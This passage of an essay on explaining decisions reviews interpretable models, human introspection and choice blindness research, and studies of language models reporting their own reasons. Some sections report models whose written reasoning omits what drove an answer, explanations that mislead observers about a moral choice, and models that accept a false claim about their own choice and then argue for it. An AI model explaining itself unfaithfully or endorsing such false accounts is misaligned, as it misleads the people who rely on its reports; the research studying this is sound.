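Rudin would remove the opaque model altogether. If any explanation short of the full model is partly wrong, she argues, high-stakes decisions should use models that are their own explanation. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

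- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences.

A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ sets how much each rule counts against a list. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one error in every 100 cases. The search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS proved in under a minute that no list did better on this measure.

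Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge who can read a model can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

However, COMPAS is a black box mostly because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the owner published it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about complicated models that learn from data. A 2018 contest on credit data is more relevant. Its organisers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but readable models performed just as well.

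Rudin offers a reason to expect accurate simple models in other fields too. A limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. She presents this as a theory that would explain her experience, and accepts that some fields may need a black box.

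Inspecting a model can also reveal a danger before anyone is harmed. Rich Caruana's team found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The records correctly showed that more of these patients survived, but this was because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the ratings to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma.

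London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. A trial of that decision would expose the problem, but patients might die whom a doctor could have saved by reading the model. He also warns that when people can read a model, they are tempted to mistake correlations for causes.

A readable model is a faithful explanation of its own decisions, but it can still be unjust or wrong. The three rules count being a young man against a defendant, and they predict arrest rather than crime. Anyone can see this and object. The rejected applicant could likewise check a published scorecard against her own CV, but the scorecard would not show her whether experience makes people better at the job.

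### Whether simple models give up accuracy

Much of the recent evidence concerns additive models, which give each feature its own score and add the scores up. In the earlier LIME example, more experience was worth 30 points to an applicant without a certificate and 39 to one with a certificate. A basic additive model has to give both applicants the same number of points for that experience. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that such models lose accuracy when complex interactions between features dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets.

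Newer interpretable models narrow the gap with black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beat ordinary interpretable models on nearly every data set tested and performed as well as black boxes or slightly worse. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fit a simple weighted sum for each new case. Over 386 evaluations, their method was 1.1 percentage points behind the opaque model it draws on. But that opaque model still determines which past cases the sum is fitted to, so an applicant could see her weights without learning where they came from.

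Some models that researchers call readable are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds that the curves in standard additive models with paired features are often too irregular to compare with what experts know. He restricts each pair to one smooth hill or valley, and on six data sets his models were about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, notes that different sets of curves can fit the same data. Two readable models could therefore divide the credit between age and experience as arbitrarily as LIME can, even though each would be faithful to its own calculations.

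A firm cannot simply pick the best readable method from a list. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 data sets. For tasks with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to interview someone, none was consistently best, and methods that search for the smallest model took much longer to train.

Evidence from tabular data may not apply to mammograms, where a single pixel means nothing alone. Rudin describes networks that identify a bird by matching parts of a photograph to typical parts of known species, about as accurately as the black boxes they were derived from. A similar network could show a radiologist which earlier tumour a shadow resembled, but not necessarily why it treated the two as alike.

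Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The black box could be exempt if the readable model were just 1.1 percentage points less accurate, which means 11 more errors in 1,000 decisions. Her milder proposal would make organisations report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the black box's extra accuracy justified its opacity. Eleven errors could matter a great deal in cancer screening. A firm that uses a model for hiring may not know which model made more mistakes, because it never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

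## How well people and language models report what drove a decision

The equal opacity argument works only if people often misreport their reasons, and Peters's argument works only if they are usually right, but neither side has measured how often people report them correctly. To measure this, a researcher must find out what drove a decision without relying on the decision-maker's account. She can change one feature of the situation and see whether the decision changes, or record many decisions and calculate which features they depended on. Psychologists have used both methods on people for decades, and researchers now use them on language models too.

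### The stocking experiment and its critics

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported the experiment behind the story of Josephine. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then asked why. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when interviewers asked.

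Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as a stranger would, by asking what could plausibly have caused them. For example, people would expect quality, rather than position, to influence a choice of stockings. In a more direct test of this idea, students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students' copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so reading the passage had taught the first group nothing about its influence.

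In a third experiment, which is closer to a job interview, students watched a teacher with a foreign accent answer questions either warmly or coldly. His appearance, accent and mannerisms were the same in both versions, but students who saw the cold one disliked all three and said that these had lowered their opinion of him. In fact, their low opinion of him had made them rate these traits worse. Similarly, a recruiter who dislikes an applicant because of her age could come to see her experience as inadequate, and then believe that this was why he disliked her.

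Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged the limits of these studies. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In other studies, the factor that people named may have mattered more than the one the researchers had changed. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people are sometimes right about their reasons, but thought this was only when a common-sense theory happened to fit the case.

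Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), object that the interviewers asked the shoppers about the wrong thing, an argument they credit to the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978). People usually inspect a row from left to right, and these shoppers did. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the previous one and prefers the new pair if it is no worse. When all the pairs are identical, this rule leads her to choose the last pair. The rule is about quality, so she is right to say that she chose by quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one he saw on Thursday, though nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced him.

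This is a better defence of the shopper's sincerity than of her answer's usefulness. Someone who heard only that she had chosen by quality could not predict that she would have picked a different pair if the researchers had reversed the row. The same defence would cover a biased recruiter. If his dislike of young applicants makes a short CV look even shorter, and he rejects an applicant because of how it looks, then lack of experience was the immediate cause and he is correct to give it as his reason. But he would have interviewed an older applicant with the same CV, which is what the rejected applicant is complaining about.

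*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection on philosophical grounds. It argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. But an applicant who suspects discrimination also wants to know about the causes.

Other criticisms concern the general claim that people have no special access to their reasons. Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated the claim in a way that no evidence could refute, and that several of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistical tests. When they reanalysed one of these studies, they found clear evidence that people did have this access. Newell and Shanks also cite later experiments in which people's own reports predicted their responses better than outside observers did.

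### What people say they weighed

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people about features they could see when they chose. Across five studies with 1,144 participants, some made choices and others tried to work out how the first group had chosen.

Each chooser made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described both options by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards the chooser rated how much she had cared about each feature. The researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained her choices. In the standard model of such choices, an option's value is

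w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is the option's score on a feature and each w is the weight the person gives to that feature. She takes the option with the higher value. If she always takes the larger home whatever else is in the table, the calculation will give size a large weight and everything else a weight near zero.

People often simplify decisions by relying on a single feature, weighting every feature they consider equally, or noting only which option is better on each feature, not by how much. The researchers' calculations allowed for all three shortcuts. Only 40 per cent of the choosers followed the standard model. Earlier studies had assumed that everybody did, which probably distorted their estimates of how well people know their own reasons.

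For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
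| Average without people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Choosers who reported all their shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes used a single feature, so they could score a perfect 1 by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly. The film study had the lowest correlation and was the only one in which choices had a real consequence, since participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked.

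Morris and colleagues used observers to test Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about their own reasons than a stranger could infer. Each observer saw all 100 choices made by one chooser and earned more money for describing that person's weights and shortcuts more accurately. The choosers were more accurate even without this incentive, so they must have had some information that their choices did not reveal. Morris and colleagues think this information probably came from introspection, but they cannot rule out that choosers relied on memories of earlier decisions or on theories about themselves. Two findings make those alternatives less likely. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in characteristics such as age and background.

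These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who on average forecast a correlation of 0.44. The highest forecast was 0.80, made by only three of them. Senior academics were the least accurate, with an average forecast of 0.32. The specialists were much better at predicting how many people would report their shortcuts correctly, with an average forecast of 36 per cent.

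Average accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate a particular recruiter will be, because participants ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The researchers gave them an attention test, a reasoning test and questionnaires about how well they thought they knew themselves, but none of these reliably predicted who would be accurate. An applicant therefore shouldn't put much faith in a recruiter's explanation just because the recruiter seems self-aware.

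### Why a high correlation can miss a bias

A mostly accurate report of the weights behind a decision can still be wrong about the one that matters to the applicant. For example, a hypothetical recruiter might correctly report how much weight they gave to eight features but misreport the weight they gave to age.

| Feature | Weight in his decisions | Weight he reports |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | 0.8 | 0.8 |
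| Skills test | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Grades | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| References | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Being over 30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Certificate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cover letter | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short commute | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hobbies | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.84, above the average for the first home study. His report would give a good idea of how he chooses between most applicants, but it would mislead a 25-year-old about her grounds for complaint.

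People are also more likely to misreport the influence of age than that of a kitchen. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may prefer not to know about their social biases, or may know about them and not want to say so. People have little reason to hide a dislike of traffic. The experiment made accurate reports easier in other ways. The researchers set out the features in a table and later asked about each one by name, and participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. A recruiter, by contrast, reads an untidy CV, perhaps while thinking about something else, and gives the applicant one sentence in his own words.

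The study is compatible with the stocking experiment because people can often say how much weight they gave to features they were deliberately comparing, but may still miss other influences, such as where an option sits in a row. Morris and colleagues propose testing this by adding subtle visual cues known to change people's choices and seeing whether people can report the change.

The fitted weights are estimates based on the assumptions that a person's weights stay the same over all 100 choices and that features do not interact. Where those assumptions fail, an accurate reporter may look inaccurate, so Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds on accuracy for this kind of choice.

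### The same kind of test on language models

Adam Morris also took part in a similar experiment on language models. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first gave new preferences to two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They did this by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on chosen examples. The examples showed 100 characters, each choosing a different kind of thing, such as a flat for Macbeth or a refrigerator for Thor. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100 for features such as a flat's size and ceiling height, so Macbeth might prefer small flats with low ceilings. The examples showed what the characters chose but never mentioned the weights.

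The researchers then had each model make 5,000 new choices for the characters and calculated the weights it was using. These closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had acquired the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without fine-tuning, the models gave answers that were almost unrelated to those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the fine-tuned models could not have produced their reports from common sense about what people like in a flat.

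Further training made the reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, such as a model's own assumptions about which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Across 100 new characters for whom no preferences had been trained, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

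The recruiter Peters describes makes a false reason true by changing his later decisions to fit it. Plunkett and colleagues instead trained the models to give reports that fit their decisions. Correcting the reports is more useful to someone who wants to know why a firm has already rejected her.

The training, however, requires correct reports to train on. Plunkett and colleagues had these because they had chosen the weights themselves. A firm would first have to estimate the weights in its hiring model from the model's decisions, and it could then print those estimates in the letter instead of training the model to report them. The training would be more useful if it carried over from cases where the firm knew the weights to cases where it did not. It did carry over to Jean Valjean's choice of cereal, but Plunkett and colleagues tested this only on choices that involve weighing up features.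 They also leave open whether the models were examining anything inside themselves, because the training that gave a model its preferences may also have made it likely to describe them correctly.

### Why the two sets of figures cannot be ranked

Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models' correlations are similar to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. The experiments differ too much to conclude that people are slightly better than trained models and much better than untrained ones.

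| | Morris and colleagues | Plunkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | The choosers' own | Random weights from fine-tuning, or the model's own assumptions |
| Features per choice | 9 | 5 |
| Earlier choices available when reporting | Yes, from memory | No |
| How they calculated the correlation | For each person, then averaged | Across all characters and features together |
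| Result | 0.80, 0.86 and 0.57 | 0.54 and 0.50, then 0.74 and 0.75 after training |

Memory probably helped people most. A person who had just chosen between homes 100 times could recall that she kept taking the larger one. The models made their choices and gave their reports in separate conversations, so they could not look back at what they had chosen. Common sense also helped people, who know without introspection that most tenants dislike traffic, but it was no help with Macbeth's random tastes. Half the people choosing homes also made the task easy by using a single feature. On the other hand, the models had received specific training in the preferences they were describing.

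Comparing each group with its own control is safer. The choosers did better than observers who had seen every choice they made, and the fine-tuned models did better than the original models. Both therefore had some knowledge of their own preferences that general knowledge does not explain, but the experiments cannot show which had more.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

Weights suit choices with a short list of features, but most explanations are in ordinary prose. Early tests of language models checked whether the prose left out something that influenced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, and their written reasoning justified the answer without mentioning the pattern. This was important evidence that chain-of-thought reasoning can omit what influenced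 an answer.

Such tests have become less informative because newer models seldom fall for the cues. If a model ignores the cue, its explanation has nothing to omit, and it passes the test whether or not it would have been honest. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. It does not arise for their own measure of how much explanations help an observer predict answers, which they call the normalised simulatability gain. If A is the share of answers predicted correctly without explanations and B the share with them,

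gain = (B − A) / (1 − A).

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, observers predicted 72.50 per cent of answers correctly without its explanations and 82.05 per cent with them. This improvement of 9.55 percentage points, out of a possible 27.50, is a gain of 34.7 per cent. A negative gain would mean that explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues drew 7,000 pairs of questions from seven data sets. Models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether an employee was about to leave. Except in a set of moral dilemmas, each pair described two real cases that differed in at most two features. When the researchers tried an earlier method that edited cases automatically, it produced medically inconsistent patients from breast cancer records. Using real cases avoided this problem. Five language models acted as observers,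 including four of the 18 that the researchers tested.

Every model's explanations helped the observers. The smallest model had the lowest gain (11 per cent), but above a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest gain (37 per cent), while Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 4.5 had a gain of 28 per cent. More reasoning also made little difference. The researchers could read the Qwen models' full chain-of-thought, which was about five times as long as the final explanation and helped the observers less.

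The average gain was 43 per cent on diabetes cases but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. One dilemma involved a vehicle that would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers put the women in the vehicle's path instead, the model chose to swerve into the men. An observer who had believed its explanation would have expected it to continue straight ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

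Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The definition does not require that the observers would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

The swapped dilemma looks like a model hiding a preference about sex behind a neutral principle. The income data gave little sign that models generally do this. Explanations there were more likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. This is somewhat reassuring for an applicant who fears concealed discrimination, but an explanation that misdescribes the effect of her qualifications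 could still lead her to take the wrong steps.

### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation can help an observer without containing any information about the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the observer's gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. The original explanations helped more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

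The models therefore have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but most of the benefit came from explanations that any capable model could have written about the case. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people explain their decisions mostly by applying shared ideas about plausible causes. The results don't show that people have a larger advantage over outsiders than models do, because the outsiders had different tasks. Morris's observers studied 100 choices and tried to describe one particular person, while the substitute models explained their own answers, which happened to match those of the original models.

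Explanations also made the observers less likely to predict changes that did not occur. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, the observers wrongly predicted a different one in 17 to 39 per cent of cases without explanations, and in 12 to 20 per cent with them. The two observers that predicted best without explanations improved by only about five percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. The gain of 34.7 per cent therefore depends partly on which observer reads the explanations. Because the observers were programs, the figure also does not show how much a rejected applicant would learn from an explanation.

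Even a perfect account of a model's usual criteria can lead to wrong predictions, because the model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limited the possible gain in prediction to 78 per cent for one Qwen model and 91 per cent for one Gemma model. The two models' actual gains were about 35 per cent, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

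Researchers have used the method mainly on yes-or-no questions, in settings where the models had no obvious incentive to mislead. It also yields averages, so a firm could know that its model's explanations have a gain of 35 per cent without knowing whether a particular explanation is misleading.

### Supplying the fact that a model said was missing

Some explanations can be tested one at a time. If a recruiter says he rejected an applicant because she had no certificate, someone can add a certificate to her CV and ask him to decide again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test on language models. The "candidates" were possible answers to factual questions, each with a short profile.

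In one example, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, had six films to choose from. It picked one and wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football, it kept its original answer. The added statement about the death did not need to be true, because the model's stated reason for ruling out the film was only that the profile did not mention the death.

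The results over many questions were mixed. With three models and four possible answers, only the relevant sentence moved the model to the rejected option in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant sentence did in 7. This difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the two sentences had the same effect in nearly all of the roughly 380 cases. Three other models showed a weaker difference (10 against 6) that could easily have been chance. With six possible answers, the counts for the first three models were 32 and 15, and the difference was not significant after the correction.

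The clearest result concerned the option the model had named as rejected, not its stated reason. In tests with six possible answers, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence either to that option or to one the model had not mentioned. In 36 cases the choice changed only when he added it to the named option, and in 9 cases only when he added it to the unmentioned one. The named option was usually the model's second choice, and a small change may be enough to move a second choice into first place. If a firm added a certificate to the applicant's CV and its model then accepted her, the firm would have to check that an irrelevant addition did not have the same effect.

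Rastogi also found that the relevant sentences fitted their surroundings better than the irrelevant ones, which could explain part of the difference between them. He concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions. The first version of his scoring program mistook the rejected option for the chosen one in 17 per cent of the responses that could be checked, and would have produced six significant results instead of four.

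About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model reported as missing. An applicant could catch this kind of mistake by, for example, pointing to the line on her CV that lists the certificate she supposedly lacks. But a false reason may still be faithful, meaning that it did drive the decision. If a recruiter overlooks the certificate and rejects her for not having one, his stated reason is false, but it is why he rejected her. The 32 per cent therefore measures how often the models misdescribed the text, not how often they misreported what drove their choice.

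### What a direct comparison would need

Peters found in 2022 that direct comparisons of human and algorithmic explanations were lacking, and they still appear to be. Plunkett and colleagues came closest, but they compared their models with people in a different experiment, and they compared the accuracy of reported weights rather than prediction. Mayne and colleagues measured prediction but had no human decision-makers.

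Researchers could test this directly by giving recruiters and a language model the same pairs of CVs and asking both to explain their choices. They could also include a conventional hiring model with an explainer such as LIME. Observers would then predict each one's further choices, with and without the explanations. Those choices would have to include unusual applicants like the 45-year-old career changer.

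The result would still need careful reading, since observers may start with a better idea of how recruiters think. Suppose, using invented figures, that observers predict 85 per cent of a recruiter's choices without his explanations and 88 per cent with them, while for the model they predict 70 per cent without explanations and 79 per cent with them. The recruiter's explanations cut observers' errors by 20 per cent and the model's by 30 per cent, so the model's explanations are better by Mayne's measure. But an applicant who wants to know what will happen if she applies again can still predict the recruiter's choice more reliably.

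## Whether stated reasons guide later decisions

Peters's argument depends on stated reasons changing later choices, but this regulative function is hard to observe. If a recruiter says he goes by experience and then does so, he may have been going by experience all along. To test for the effect, psychologists at Lund University tricked people into explaining choices they had not made, then observed what they chose next.

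### Explaining a choice that someone else has switched

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For 3 of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

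Participants noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Counting switches they reported later, they noticed at most 26 per cent. People who could look at the photographs for as long as they liked noticed more switches than those who had two or five seconds, but it made no difference whether the two faces were alike. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice choice blindness.

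Raters found the explanations given after a switch just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others, without knowing which were which. Some fit only the face the person had not chosen. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman praised her dark hair. But other people who had not noticed the switch still described their original choice, saying they had chosen a woman for her smile while holding a picture of a solemn one.

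Detection rates vary widely between tasks. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), participants detected 40.5 per cent of 264 altered ratings. The 13 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a recruiter would miss a switch between two CVs. Two CVs differ in more ways than two faces do, and the recruiter may have studied them for longer.

### Choosing the switched face again

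In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people and then showed them all the pairs again, this time without switching anything. The table shows how often people chose the same face both times.

| What happened the first time | Same face chosen again |
|---|---|
| No switch | 93.3% |
| Switch, all trials | 56.6% |
| Switch that the person noticed | 82.5% |
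| Switch that the person did not notice | 43.8% |

After an unnoticed switch, people chose the originally rejected face more than half the time. The effect also appeared when they later rated the faces one at a time on a ten-point scale. The face they had first chosen scored 1.2 points more than the other without a switch, but only 0.2 points more with one.

The researchers ran a second experiment, with 40 new participants, to check whether people had simply grown fonder of a face because they had looked at it for longer. Half went through a similar procedure with the card trick, and stuck with their original choice in about 62 per cent of switched trials. The other half held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, and stuck with their original choice in 78 per cent of those trials. Familiarity may therefore explain part of the change, but not all of it.

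Everyone who received a switched face also had to explain the choice, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of believing one had made the choice. A mistaken belief about one's choice can also lead people to reject an outcome they wanted. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people did this when they had reached the outcome through an incorrect action, and that it changed their later preferences.

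### Political opinions a week later

Measuring the effect of giving reasons requires comparing people who give them with people who don't. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that made this comparison, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to return Swedish elementary schools to national control. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed now appeared to disagree.

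All participants had to read out and confirm each answer, and half also had to explain it. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the false ones. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

The next table gives the average movement towards the false answer, in points on a 100-point scale, calculated from Strandberg and colleagues' combined estimates for the two experiments.

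| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and confirmed it | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted the false answer and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected the false answer, no reasons asked | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected the false answer, reasons asked | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Among people who accepted a false answer, those who had argued for it shifted their opinions about 1.5 times as far as the others in the first few minutes, and almost twice as far after a week. A week later, 41 per cent of the accepted false answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original opinion. The figures were 12 and 17 per cent for answers that the tablet had not altered.

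These numbers overstate the trick's effect on a typical opinion, because people mostly accepted false answers on questions where they had been less confident. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, even those people corrected. In that comparison, altered answers moved about 12 or 13 points further than unaltered ones in the first few minutes. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

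The extra effect of giving reasons is less certain still. A few minutes later, it was about 3 points across all the altered answers in each experiment, and neither result was statistically significant. The effect was significant only among the altered answers that people accepted, and the two groups compared there may not have been comparable. People who had to explain themselves corrected about 55 per cent of the altered answers, while the others corrected about 45 per cent. If having to explain led people with firmer opinions to notice the alterations, those who still accepted them would have had weaker opinions and might have shifted further even without giving reasons. This bias may be small, because the difference in correction rates was not significant once the researchers allowed for confidence and strength of opinion.

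Other studies have not always found lasting changes. Taya, Gupta and colleagues used faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), and according to Strandberg and colleagues, the change in preference had disappeared a week later. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's survey answers during a Swedish election campaign. People noticed at most 22 per cent of the changes, and some voting intentions shifted. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues tried the method in Argentina in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), but voting intentions did not change. Participants were less confident about altered answers, even when they had not detected the alteration. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made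 people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

### Keeping to the wrong choice

Peters's argument requires that a false account of oneself can guide later choices, and these experiments show that it can. They also show that such an account can lead people to prefer an option they had not chosen. Suppose a recruiter prefers one of two applicants, but a colleague mixes up the files and congratulates him on picking the other. The recruiter explains the choice by praising her references, and the next time he compares the two, he ranks her first. His decision now matches his explanation, but the applicant he originally preferred has lost her place because of the mix-up.

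The people who corrected the false answers protected themselves by remembering what they had actually thought. Wanting to be consistent does not protect people who have accepted a false answer, because they try to be consistent with whatever they believe they said.

The experiments also did not test whether people apply their stated reasons to new cases, which is what matters most to other applicants. On Peters's account, a person who says he chose a woman for her dark hair should give more weight to dark hair when choosing between faces he has never seen. But Johansson and colleagues showed people the same faces again, and Strandberg and colleagues repeated the same statements. Someone can come to like a particular face or school policy without applying the reason he gave to anything else.

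It is also unclear whether social pressure caused the changes. Strandberg and colleagues think it more likely that people infer their opinions partly from what they seem to have said before. For example, someone who had marked 80 on the scale and then accepted a false answer of 30 might settle at 55, giving equal weight to both. If she then explained the false answer, she would have further evidence that she believed it. The researchers also note that giving reasons to an experimenter may work as a public commitment, which is closer to Peters's theory. They suggest testing this by comparing people in roles that carry more or less commitment, such as politicians and entertainers.

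Which explanation is right matters most for a recruiter whose rejection letters no colleague reads. If the effect depends on commitment to an audience, writing those letters would have little effect on him. In the second experiment, people spent an average of 93 seconds on their explanations. Among those who accepted a false answer, the ones who talked for longer did not change their opinions more, which counts against the simple idea that more arguing produces more commitment.

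### Telling a language model that it chose the other answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people and language models, using a task that helps train such models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers from a model, and developers use their choices to adjust the model.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of each person's choices, the researchers presented the rejected answer as the one selected and asked the person to justify choosing it. Participants did not report the switch in 91 per cent of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four switches.

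Their justifications were less uniform than that suggests:

| Content of the justification | Share of the 200 switched trials |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Described the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the answer they had been shown | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either answer | 35.5% |

Only a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the switched answer. In one, a participant had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the switched answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. About a third of the justifications still matched the original choice, as the remarks about the smiling woman did. Language models classified the justifications, and Wu checked the results by hand. Wu did not ask participants to choose again, so this part of the study tested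 whether people notice a switch, not whether it changes their later decisions.

Wu tested fifteen models from eight companies on 200 pairs of answers. After each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, Wu congratulated it on preferring the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1 to 33 per cent of the time. When DeepSeek-V3 accepted it in a pilot test, it praised the answer it had just called unhelpful and criticised the one it had just recommended.

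The models had an advantage over the people because they could check their first answer, which was still in the conversation, while the participants had no record of their choice. To see how much the record helped, Wu ran the test again with models that had given only the letter of their choice, without reasons. Acceptance of the false statements rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. In DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, even though its letter was still in the conversation. Six models still rejected nearly all the false statements, and one rejected more of them than before.

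Wu concludes that the models that got worse had been matching the false statement against the text of their reasons rather than monitoring themselves. That may well be true, but matching text can still be useful, since having the reasons on record made some models harder to mislead about their own decisions. A recruiter who looks up his notes before answering a complaint does something similar, and the complainant is better off than if the recruiter had relied on memory.

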